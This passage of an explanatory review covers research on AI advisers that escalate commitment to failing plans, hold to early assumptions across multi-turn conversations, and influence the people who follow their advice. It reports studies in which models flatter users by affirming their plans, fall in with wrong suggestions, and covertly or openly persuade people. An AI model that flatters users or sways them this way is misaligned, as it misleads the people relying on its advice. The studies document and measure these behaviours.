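In the third study, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding how to divide the money. In every trial, the first choice had been their own and had turned out badly. When one copy made the decision as the executive and the other only advised, the pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). When the two copies decided together as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 (99.2%).

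In the first study, by contrast, when o4-mini decided alone after its own choice had failed, it never gave the failing division more than 8 of the 20 million. If escalation in the third study means giving that division most of the money, just adding an adviser raised the rate from zero to almost half. The pair with an adviser also resembles Karin and her assistant, since she decides and it advises.

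However, the reporting makes the result hard to trust. The paper gives the average share of money that went to Consumer Products as 0.462 in pairs with an adviser, 0.992 in pairs of equals, and 0.487 overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The two group figures are the same as the escalation rates, 46.2% and 99.2%, and appear to be in the wrong column. The paper therefore does not show how much money each kind of pair put into the failing division.

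The text also wrongly gives about 68 as the number of escalating pairs expected in each group if the type of pair made no difference, when 68 is the expected number of pairs that do not escalate. However, the count of escalating pairs agrees with the paper's statistical test, so the 46.2% and 99.2% may well be correct. The discussion section confusingly lists this study among those in which the model behaved rationally, then describes its result as perhaps the most worrying of all.

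Even if the numbers are right, the study doesn't show why talking led to more escalation. The two copies might have agreed too readily with each other, or the prompts for pairs might have encouraged escalation more than those for a single investor. A useful check would be to let a single model write three rounds of notes to itself before deciding. If it also escalated, the cause would be the longer deliberation, not the presence of a partner.

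### A character with reasons to escalate

In the fourth study, o4-mini plays a finance executive who has championed one division for more than twenty years. That division is now declining while its rival gains ground. The executive's stock options and reputation depend on the declining division. He is also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college. He has $50 million to divide.

The model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of the money, and at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 trials.

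This study had no control condition, such as the same executive without the stock options or the personal history. Barkett and colleagues compare the result with an even split, but there is no reason to treat that as the neutral answer. In the first study the model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money, so the pressure may have had a larger effect than they calculate. But the two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle this.

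The character also has personal reasons to favour the declining division. If his stock options gain value when the division receives more money, funding it could be sensible for him but bad for the company. The prompt includes an instruction to weigh his reputation and legacy too. A model that plays this part convincingly may be following its instructions, and may have no tendency to escalate when giving its own advice.

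The 2,000 trials are also misleading as a count of separate judgments, because the model seems to have given one of two answers to the same prompt almost every time. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, so at least a quarter of the answers were exactly that figure. The upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so about another quarter were exactly that. If 72% of the answers were the lower number and almost all the rest were the higher one, the average would be close to the reported 68.95%.

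The result still suggests a risk worth testing. Users often tell an assistant how much a project means to them, what they have given up for it and who is depending on them. An assistant that adopts this perspective might start to reason as the user would. A test would need a prompt in which the user is under these pressures and the model remains an adviser.

### Sunk-cost tests on other models

No known study has repeated Staw's full design on a newer model. Research from 2026 has tested other models for related behaviour, and the results depend on the task.

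Bose's study includes a sunk-cost test of gpt-oss-120B. The model decided whether to continue a project with poor prospects, and only some prompts mentioned an earlier investment. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the project came from a textbook case or was invented, and what personality the model was told to adopt. The earlier investment made no difference in nine of the twelve resulting comparisons. In the other three, it changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in the research on people that Bose uses as a benchmark.

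The prompts include a statement that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, which makes the right answer easy to find. Most of Arkes and Blumer's students chose to finish the inferior plane despite having similar information, so the language models do seem to differ from people. But Karin's assistant would have to infer from her brief reports about orders that stopping was more cost-effective.

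Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. *CogBias* (2026) reports an opposing result from a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues, in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected value favoured stopping. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show whether newer models have improved or whether the effect depends on the wording.

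Models also differ from each other. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game designed to measure how long people stick with a goal they would do better to abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while other models were much more or much less persistent. A result from o4-mini alone therefore does not reliably predict what another assistant would do.

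The clearest sign of persistence in recent models comes from a task that requires them to notice failure themselves. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that look up information to answer a question. The researchers gave each agent a ready-made record of failed searches and measured how often it switched strategies. For comparison, they also gave it a record of searches that had returned neutral documents.

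Eight of the nine models tested this way switched less often after the dead ends. The drop was largest for a Qwen model and ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for the other seven. Two dead ends were enough to cause a large drop in the Qwen model, while the other models showed smaller decreases or none as the number of dead ends grew.

The agents may have been continuing the pattern in the record rather than valuing the effort already spent, because language models tend to produce text that resembles what they have just read. The researchers wrote the record of failed searches in advance, so the agents hadn't done that work themselves. Either way, a long record of work on one plan could make an assistant less likely to suggest another to a user, even if it has no stake in the plan and would reject it when asked directly.

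The experiment measures changes in search strategy, with no money at risk and no user who might object, so the size of the drop can't be applied to business advice. But it does suggest a better test for an assistant than a single investment question. Researchers could give a model several weeks of disappointing sales reports and its own earlier advice, and have the user ask only about the next purchase. They could then repeat the test with the same sales figures but without the earlier advice, and compare how often the model questions the whole plan in each case.

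## Experiments on people who receive advice

Karin loses nothing from bad advice until she acts on it. Researchers have tested whether advice changes what people do, whether the first advice influences them most, and whether that influence grows over repeated conversations. The results seem to conflict, partly because some experiments measure people's opinions and others measure what they do with money.

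### Advice to continue a failing project

The experiments closest to Karin's situation predate chatbots. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment*, gave people a failing project. Staw's students had only financial results to go on, but these people also received advice from experts. Participants put more into the project when the experts recommended continuing and cut back when they recommended withdrawing.

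In a second experiment, participants learned that the advice might be biased, and it influenced them less. In a third, they knew for certain that the experts were trying to manipulate them. They relied on the advice less, but still couldn't ignore it completely.

These results suggest that an adviser can get people out of a failing project as well as keep them in it. If Karin's assistant had told her to stop after the photographs, she might have listened. The results also suggest that warning people about the adviser only partly protects them. Similarly, the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model was still sometimes misled.

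A warning has a similar effect when the adviser is a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked to an OpenAI model that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The model was less persuasive when a label disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. But such a label wouldn't help Karin, because her assistant has assumed too much about demand and has no campaign to disclose.

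### The weight of the first answer

Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's participants got their advice when the project was already failing, so the experiments don't show whether advice has more influence when it comes at the start. Researchers have to present the same information in different orders to test that.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when people read Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative.

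When the summary came first, the two sources moved people's attitudes an average of 0.250 points further in the direction each source favoured than when the reviews came first. For intention to buy, the difference was 0.221 points. A simple preference for whatever comes first would not explain this, because the summary would gain about as much influence by coming first as the reviews would lose by coming second, and the average would hardly change.

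The average rose because order mattered only for the summary. The summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points when people saw it first and 0.39 when they saw it second, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The reviews could overturn a first impression from the AI, but the summary did much less to change an impression from the reviews. This may be partly sensible, since a summary of reviews adds little once people have read a few.

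The effect also depended on whether the summary was favourable. The researchers' statistical model implies that a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came first, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. Moving a positive summary from second place to first added just 0.14 points. The seller's description had probably left people fairly positive already, so their attitudes had less room to rise. The first answer Karin received was a yes to an idea she already liked, so this experiment gives little reason to think that the yes alone changed her opinion much.

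Participants often failed to notice the AI's influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27%. A user in Karin's position might similarly believe that she had reached her decision on her own.

In a larger experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle or not included. The summaries moved people's attitudes, intentions and policy views towards the stance they supported. Summaries at the top moved attitudes slightly further than those in the middle, but placement made no detectable difference to intentions.

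Experts also shift their estimates towards an AI's when they work in their own field. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, the specialists gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. A specialist who first answered 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%.

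Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but the specialists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. The experiment therefore measures how much weight people give to advice, and moving halfway towards advice is reasonable if it is about as reliable as one's own judgment. The 0.44 may also be too high, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Looking at an image again could improve an estimate, which would bring it closer to the AI's figure if that was also more accurate than the first estimate.

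The advice made the specialists more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But in 38 of 560 judgments (about 7%), a specialist who was initially on the right side of a medically important threshold ended up on the wrong side, along with the AI. In 29 judgments, the AI helped a specialist move from the wrong side to the right one. Advice that helps on average can still leave some people worse off, and Karin has less expertise to rely on than a pathologist.

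Later information can undo an early influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, people came to believe it more, but a later correction reversed the increase. This result and the customer reviews suggest that people easily let go of a first answer if someone gives them a good reason to doubt it, which nobody does in Karin's conversation.

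### From advice to action

People have nothing at stake when they rate a camera for an imaginary friend. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about people's own lives, in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

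Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Discussing a personal matter therefore raised the rate by about 16 percentage points.

The trial can't show how many people would have taken the same step without the advice, because no group discussed a personal problem without receiving advice. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor may already be close to booking an appointment. The answers are also self-reported, and people may misremember what they did or adjust their answers to please the researchers.

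The most worrying result for someone like Karin is that people in a study by Luettgau and colleagues reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no clear difference from low-stakes advice. The researchers used language models to rate how consequential each conversation's advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. The result is a correlation, though, and most participants brought relatively minor problems.

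Following advice about a personal problem brought no special benefit. People who had discussed such a problem felt slightly worse just after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers also filtered out replies that looked harmful, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when people follow bad advice.

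An experiment with real money found no effect of advice on donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI group pledged an average of £25.80, the human-advice group £28.30 and the group without advice £30.40. These differences were small enough to be chance.

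People nevertheless rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. A study that measured only opinions of the advice might have concluded that the AI was very influential.

This is probably because the AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. When the researchers asked the same model how to split the money with no participant involved, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average.

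Advice that follows the user's own plan is unlikely to change the average donation, but it can still do harm. If Karin has an idea for a shop and the assistant agrees with it, her idea stays the same, but she doesn't hear the objection another adviser might have raised. To detect that harm, researchers would need to compare agreeable advice with critical advice, because a comparison with no advice might not reveal it.

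The experiment also does not rule out a modest effect. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by only about 2.4 to 1.

Other experiments show that conversation with an AI that pushes in one direction can change what people do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on what people did and what they thought. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

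### Influence over days and weeks

Karin talks to her assistant for months, so if each conversation made her a little more willing to follow the next recommendation, the small effects could add up to a large one.

A five-day trial at Google DeepMind offers some evidence of this. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss a different relationship topic with a language model each day. Participants' reported willingness to take the advice rose by 0.08 points per session, or about a third of a point from the first day to the last. They also felt closer to the model and rated it more competent and useful.

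The researchers expected personalisation to matter, so they gave summaries of earlier conversations to one version of the model and a profile based on a long questionnaire to another. On the first day, people using either version were less willing to take advice than people using an ordinary model. Willingness rose slightly faster with the questionnaire version, while the summaries did not detectably change the rate. Most of the increase came with repeated use, whichever version people had.

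This is evidence that trust increases gradually, though only slightly, and trusting an adviser is different from being committed to a plan. The topic changed each day, so participants never had to decide whether to continue with something the model had recommended earlier. The researchers also relied on participants' reports of what they would do with the advice and didn't observe what they did.

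A much longer experiment found almost no build-up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

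Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The comparison is a serious problem for the idea that subtle influence inevitably accumulates over weeks of ordinary use. But it doesn't measure how much influence each covert argument had, because an economic policy may rarely come up when people ask a chatbot about recipes or work. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

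Influence can accumulate across conversations only if some of it lasts until the next one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained after a month without reinforcement.

Karin's assistant agrees with her, whereas the covert chatbot in the political experiments argued against people's views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations designed to weaken people's existing views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to strengthen those views did not increase it. The second result conflicts with Chandra and colleagues' model, in which certainty grows steadily, and with Batista and Griffiths' number game, in which confidence rose. Confidence may have less room to grow in long-held political views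 than in a guess about a number rule or a new business idea.

The more important difference is that Karin spends money between conversations. Her opinion can drift back within a month, but she would still have to repay a loan. In the shop calculation, each payment made the next one easier to justify even if her confidence stayed the same. A single recommendation that she acts on quickly could therefore have consequences that outlast its effect on her opinion. None of the political experiments tests this, because their participants had nothing to buy.

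### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and what the adviser was trying to do.

| What the researchers measured | What the adviser did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political attitude (Velez and colleagues) | Argued covertly for eight weeks | Shift of 1 percentage point |
| Political attitude (Velez and colleagues) | Argued openly, once | Shift of 21 percentage points |
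| Reported action (Luettgau and colleagues) | Advised on a personal problem | 75.6% said they followed the advice, against 59.5% after a chat about hobbies |
| Reported willingness to take advice (Akbulut and colleagues) | Advised on a new topic each day | Small rise over five days |
| Choice about a real prize (Maier and colleagues) | Mostly agreed with the person's plan | No detectable change |
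| Real donation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Tried to raise money | Nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers |

People's reports of following advice are the weakest evidence of its effect, since more than half of the hobby group also reported following advice. Choices with real money are more convincing, but the results differ. The AI that mostly agreed with people had no detectable effect on their donations, while the one that asked for money was highly effective. The two results on political attitudes also differ greatly. A clear, direct recommendation seems to matter more than how many weeks a person spends with a chatbot.

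Karin gets a direct recommendation, but for something she already wanted to do. The experiments don't show how these two features combine. The recommendation may have turned a vague wish into a purchase, or she may have been about to open the shop anyway.

No known experiment randomises the first recommendation and then follows people's real choices as the stakes rise. Chat logs alone can't fill this gap. They are more realistic than laboratory studies but aren't designed to show what caused a person's behaviour (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026).

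A suitable experiment could give people money to keep or invest in a small venture through several increasingly large payments. At the start, the assistant would randomly recommend going ahead, recommend checking demand first, or list the considerations without recommending anything. Everyone who invested would then get the same disappointing results and could ask for more advice before each further payment.

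The researchers could also give the assistant the whole conversation in later turns for half the participants, and only the results so far for the other half. If an early yes led to more spending only when the assistant could see its first reply, the likely cause would be the model building on its earlier words. If spending rose just as much when it couldn't, the more likely cause would be the person, who remembers the recommendation and has already paid for the first stage.

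The analysis would have to include people who never invested. Those who reach the third stage after a cautious first answer are probably unusually keen, so comparing only the people still investing would understate the effect of the early yes. The researchers would also need to work out whether stopping was still the better choice before each payment, since a late payment can be sensible, as Karin's payment for wool was in the shop calculation.

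## Experiments on whether chat models hold to their earlier answers

Nobody has randomly assigned people a first recommendation and tracked their money afterward, but researchers have run the part of that experiment that needs only a model. They give the model incomplete information, let it answer, add more information and check whether its final answer takes the new information into account. These tests cover two steps of Karin's story, where the model commits to an answer early and then builds on what it said. Most of the tasks have a known right answer, so researchers can easily tell whether the model has dropped a wrong assumption.

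### One task, whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks that models usually solve into short messages. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and, last in the researchers' listing, that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

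A model that answers just before the last message will probably say three hours. The last message makes this wrong, because Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting and so needs five hours. The model then has to revisit an assumption it made before anyone mentioned melting, which is a very small example of premise revision.

The researchers call the pieces shards. A second model simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. Besides maths, the tasks included writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, describing tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues ran 600 tasks ten times each on 15 models, totalling more than 200,000 conversations.

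Models scored 39% lower on average when given a task in shards rather than whole. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90 out of 100 would fall to about 55. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 38%.

When the researchers put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the splitting itself removed little information. In a smaller test with two models, scores dropped with as few as two messages. But translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no drop, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. Scores seem to drop when new information changes the whole answer, as Karin's news about who was buying should have done.

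The same model could also succeed or fail on the same task, depending on how the conversation went. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even at the setting that makes output least random. Laban and colleagues explain that a tiny difference in an early reply can lead to growing differences later, which resembles path dependence.

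The researchers trace much of the drop to early answers. In the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered a full solution in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They argue that the model fills the gaps with assumptions and keeps them after the user supplies the facts. The length of the answers is consistent with this. Solutions tended to grow with every attempt, and even correct programs were 27% longer than those written with the whole task given at the start, as if they still contained parts of earlier guesses.

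The comparison of early and late answers shows only a correlation, though. The timing of the answers was left to the models, and the problems that led to early answers may also have been harder.

### How much newer models lose

The 39% figure is for models available in the spring of 2025. In September 2026, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reported results for five models on the same six kinds of task, with scores from 0 to 1.

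| Model | Score lost when the task came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

These are absolute differences, which is partly why they look much smaller than the 39%. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a fairer comparison. Laban and colleagues' scores imply that it lost about .28, compared with .193 in the newer study, so some of the apparent progress comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Within the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole tasks but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on whole tasks doesn't reliably predict how much its score will drop in a conversation.

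*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, an October 2026 study of eight models, still found that scores fell by an average of 36.3 percentage points when a task was spread over several turns. The exception was code, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 scored at least 85% in every multi-turn version. The paper suggests that recent progress in conversational coding may be the reason. If so, training can greatly reduce the problem, at least where a program can check the answer, which it can't do for business advice.

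*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of loss on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Letting the models look up documents improved their answers but didn't remove the loss.

### Changing what the model said earlier

A model may score lower because its own replies caused errors, or because facts are harder to collect from five messages than from one. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* separates these possibilities with counterfactual replay. The researchers replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. In the snowball problem, this would remove any early answer of three hours but leave Jay's facts in the same messages.

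On pass/fail tasks, the change turned 303 of the 595 conversations that had originally failed (50.9%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of the 1,329 original successes (14.7%) into failures. The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or about 6 percentage points. Across all six kinds of task, the average score rose from .550 to .577, which recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

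The average change was small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Scores rose by .223 on commands to other software and fell by .133 on code. An earlier draft of a program may contain a mistake, but it also contains work the model can reuse. Four of the models did better without their earlier replies, while DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse, by .149. Replacing the replies with "Acknowledged" removes good and bad content alike, so the average change reflects the harm the earlier replies did minus the help they gave.

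Chance probably explains some of the changes too, since a model can give a different answer when it tries the same conversation again.

Scores might also have risen because shorter conversations are easier to read. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the reply it replaced. In the 264 conversations they compared, the short replacements raised scores by .069 and the long ones by .068, so length explained almost none of the increase. This agrees with the experiment in which Huang and colleagues filled GPT-5.2's history with unrelated text.

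The team then changed one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all the later ones. They used 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did on the whole task. Among the 157 with a pass-or-fail result, changing a single reply could turn failure into success in 76 (48.4%). That figure is generous, because the researchers could try about six replies per conversation and needed only one success. When they repeated 60 of the most influential changes, 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Most single changes (57.6%) made no difference to the score, and 10.8% lowered it.

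The position of the changed reply mattered little, though there was a weak tendency for earlier replies to have more influence. If the first answer had acted as a special anchor, changing it should have helped much more than changing a later one. In two thirds of the conversations that a single change could improve, there was more than one reply whose change would have helped. The same could be true of Karin's conversation, since deleting only the first yes would leave the assumption of demand in three later replies.

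In a replay, the user's messages don't change in response to the model's answers. This matters little when the messages only list facts about snowballs, but it would matter a lot in Karin's case.

Huang and colleagues also left out the model's replies in both artificial and real conversations. On maths problems split into shards, this restored part of the lost accuracy. In one example conversation, the model invented a detail and relied on it for several turns. In another, it repeated a faulty line of reasoning until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

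In real chats, leaving out the assistant's earlier replies modestly lowered the quality of answers. Users often refer to what the assistant wrote, as when one complained that "the second one" in a list of references didn't work. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text, partly because models with the full text tended to repeat old material. But a summary such as "recommended opening an online shop because demand is proven" would still contain Karin's premise.

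### Diagnoses that models correct

A medical benchmark shows that chat models do not always keep a wrong early answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 1,035 written cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models. In one version of the test, which they call MINT, the model saw the question and the possible diagnoses first. The instructions told it to wait until it had enough information, but it could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other version, the question came after all the evidence. Both versions gave the same evidence in the same order, so the experiment controls the timing that Laban and colleagues could only observe.

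The models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns, despite being told to wait. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases before it had read anything about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

On the largest set of cases, the percentages of correct diagnoses for three of the models were:

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Question asked last |
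|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 |

The middle two columns leave out cases that a model never answered, which for Qwen2.5-3B were 27% of the total.

GPT-5-mini often answered too early, but its final results were almost the same as if it had waited. It changed about 85% of its wrong first answers to right ones and only about 2% of its right first answers to wrong ones. Fang and colleagues report that the commercial models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones.

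The size of this ratio depends on the design of the test. The remaining evidence in each case points towards the right diagnosis, so any model that uses it will make more good changes than bad ones. For the same reason, the result shows that GPT-5-mini could use later evidence to revise a wrong diagnosis it had already committed to.

Other models were less flexible. Med42-70B corrected just over half of its wrong first answers, and its final score was 11 points lower than when the question came last. The evidence was the same in both cases, so answering early seems to have made its final answers worse. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the three, changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

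Revising an answer was probably easier in this test than it would be for Karin's assistant. The model had the diagnostic question from the start and could answer it again after each new piece of evidence, whereas Karin never returns to her first question. The model also chose its answer from a list, so it had no long draft to revise.

Fang and colleagues also found that one striking piece of evidence could trigger an early answer. They placed the same laboratory results at different points in a case. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at the second turn, 13.9% at the fifth and 8.3% at the tenth. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large. Karin's market sales might have had a similar effect, since they were the one concrete fact in her first message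 and seemed to settle the question.

### Doubt without new evidence

In the medical cases, the facts required a different answer, but a user may also simply question an answer, as Karin might by writing "are you sure there's demand?" *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested three ways of questioning a model's answers. The GPT model repeated about 72% to 77% of its wrong answers. Claude repeated fewer, 57% to 59% on questions that had an answer, but corrected only 12% to 24% and replaced the rest with new mistakes. DeepSeek, by contrast, abandoned many correct answers, keeping only 57% to 69% of them.

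A model that changes its answer easily isn't necessarily good at premise revision. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that 17 models often accepted wrong suggestions about medical questions. Some models that had at first declined to answer then accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, as high as 50%. Such an assistant might withdraw its yes when Karin sounds worried and restore it when she writes that she is sure the wool would sell.

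A model's statement that it agrees with a correction is also weak evidence that it has revised its answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) concludes that a model can receive the right information, acknowledge it and still give an answer shaped by its old interpretation. If Karin's assistant agreed that sales to friends are a poor sign and then recommended a photographer, it would have acknowledged the problem without changing the plan. A test therefore has to examine what the assistant recommends next.

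### Habits that carry over between questions

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied a broader kind of persistence. They asked models a series of separate questions and recorded whether each reply showed a given behaviour, which was either hallucination (giving a false answer), refusal or sycophancy. No question depended on an earlier reply, so any behaviour that carried over would reflect habit rather than reasoning from an earlier answer.

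The researchers treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a mathematical model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current state. The two states were the presence and absence of the behaviour being studied. On one set of trivia questions, the chat model gave a false answer 44% of the time after a false answer and 32% of the time after a correct one, a difference of 12 percentage points.

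The researchers add the two chances of staying in the same state, which here gives 0.44 + 0.68 = 1.12. A sum of 1 means the previous reply makes no difference, and a sum of 2 means the model never changes state.

The sum averaged 1.31 across three models and six sets of questions. Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, at 1.57 and 1.59 on its two sets. Sycophancy scored 1.14 and 1.33, and hallucination 1.12 and 1.13. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave broadly similar results where the researchers tested them, with sums between 1.02 and 1.14 for hallucination.

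Even these sums probably exaggerate the role of memory, because Simhi and colleagues grouped similar questions together. A model that refuses one question about weapons may refuse the next because it is also about weapons, rather than because it refused the first. To check this, they kept the question the same in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared cases where the previous reply had shown the behaviour with cases where it hadn't. Their figures imply sums of about 1.03 for hallucination, 1.05 and 1.17 for refusal, and 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy.

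In this stricter test, giving a false answer hardly made the model more likely to give another. Its habit of agreeing with the user was more persistent. The test covered only one small model, and only questions on which its behaviour varied. The results suggest that replies based on the same mistaken assumption are a greater danger to Karin than a general tendency to make more mistakes after a first one. Her assistant's readiness to agree with her might also persist across turns.

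Simhi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. A model represents the text at each point as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, persistence tended to be higher where the angle was wider (the rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean exactly the same order).

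They describe this as a geometric trap. The further apart the two states are, the further the model has to move to change its behaviour. When the behaviour did change, the hidden state turned through only about 77% of the full angle on average. They interpret the shortfall as a trace of the previous state.

The correlation doesn't show that the geometry causes the persistence. Much of the correlation comes from refusal, which scored high on both measures. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones had nothing in common, most of the persistence disappeared, though the angles stayed about the same. A wide angle is therefore not enough to produce persistence.

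*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reports a similar limit for Qwen3-14B. Edits that improved the final answer when made to an earlier reply changed later hidden states more than edits that had no effect, but no single internal sign worked across all the tasks tested. These methods can't yet show which assumption a model is relying on.

### Misread intent or too much trust in earlier words

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a model in a long conversation can still do the task but misunderstands what the user wants. They dispute the idea that models lose their ability in such conversations.

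They divide the chance of a good reply into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a request it has understood, and the second is its ability to understand it. If a model solves 95% of the tasks it understands but understands only half of the conversations, it succeeds about 48% of the time.

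On this view, an early guess is reasonable because users want a helpful reply, not endless questions. The trouble starts when the model treats the user's next fragment as approval of its guess. The simulated user makes this worse by never objecting. Karin's second message is similarly ambiguous. She might be asking how to get more orders, or whether a few orders from friends are a reason to stop.

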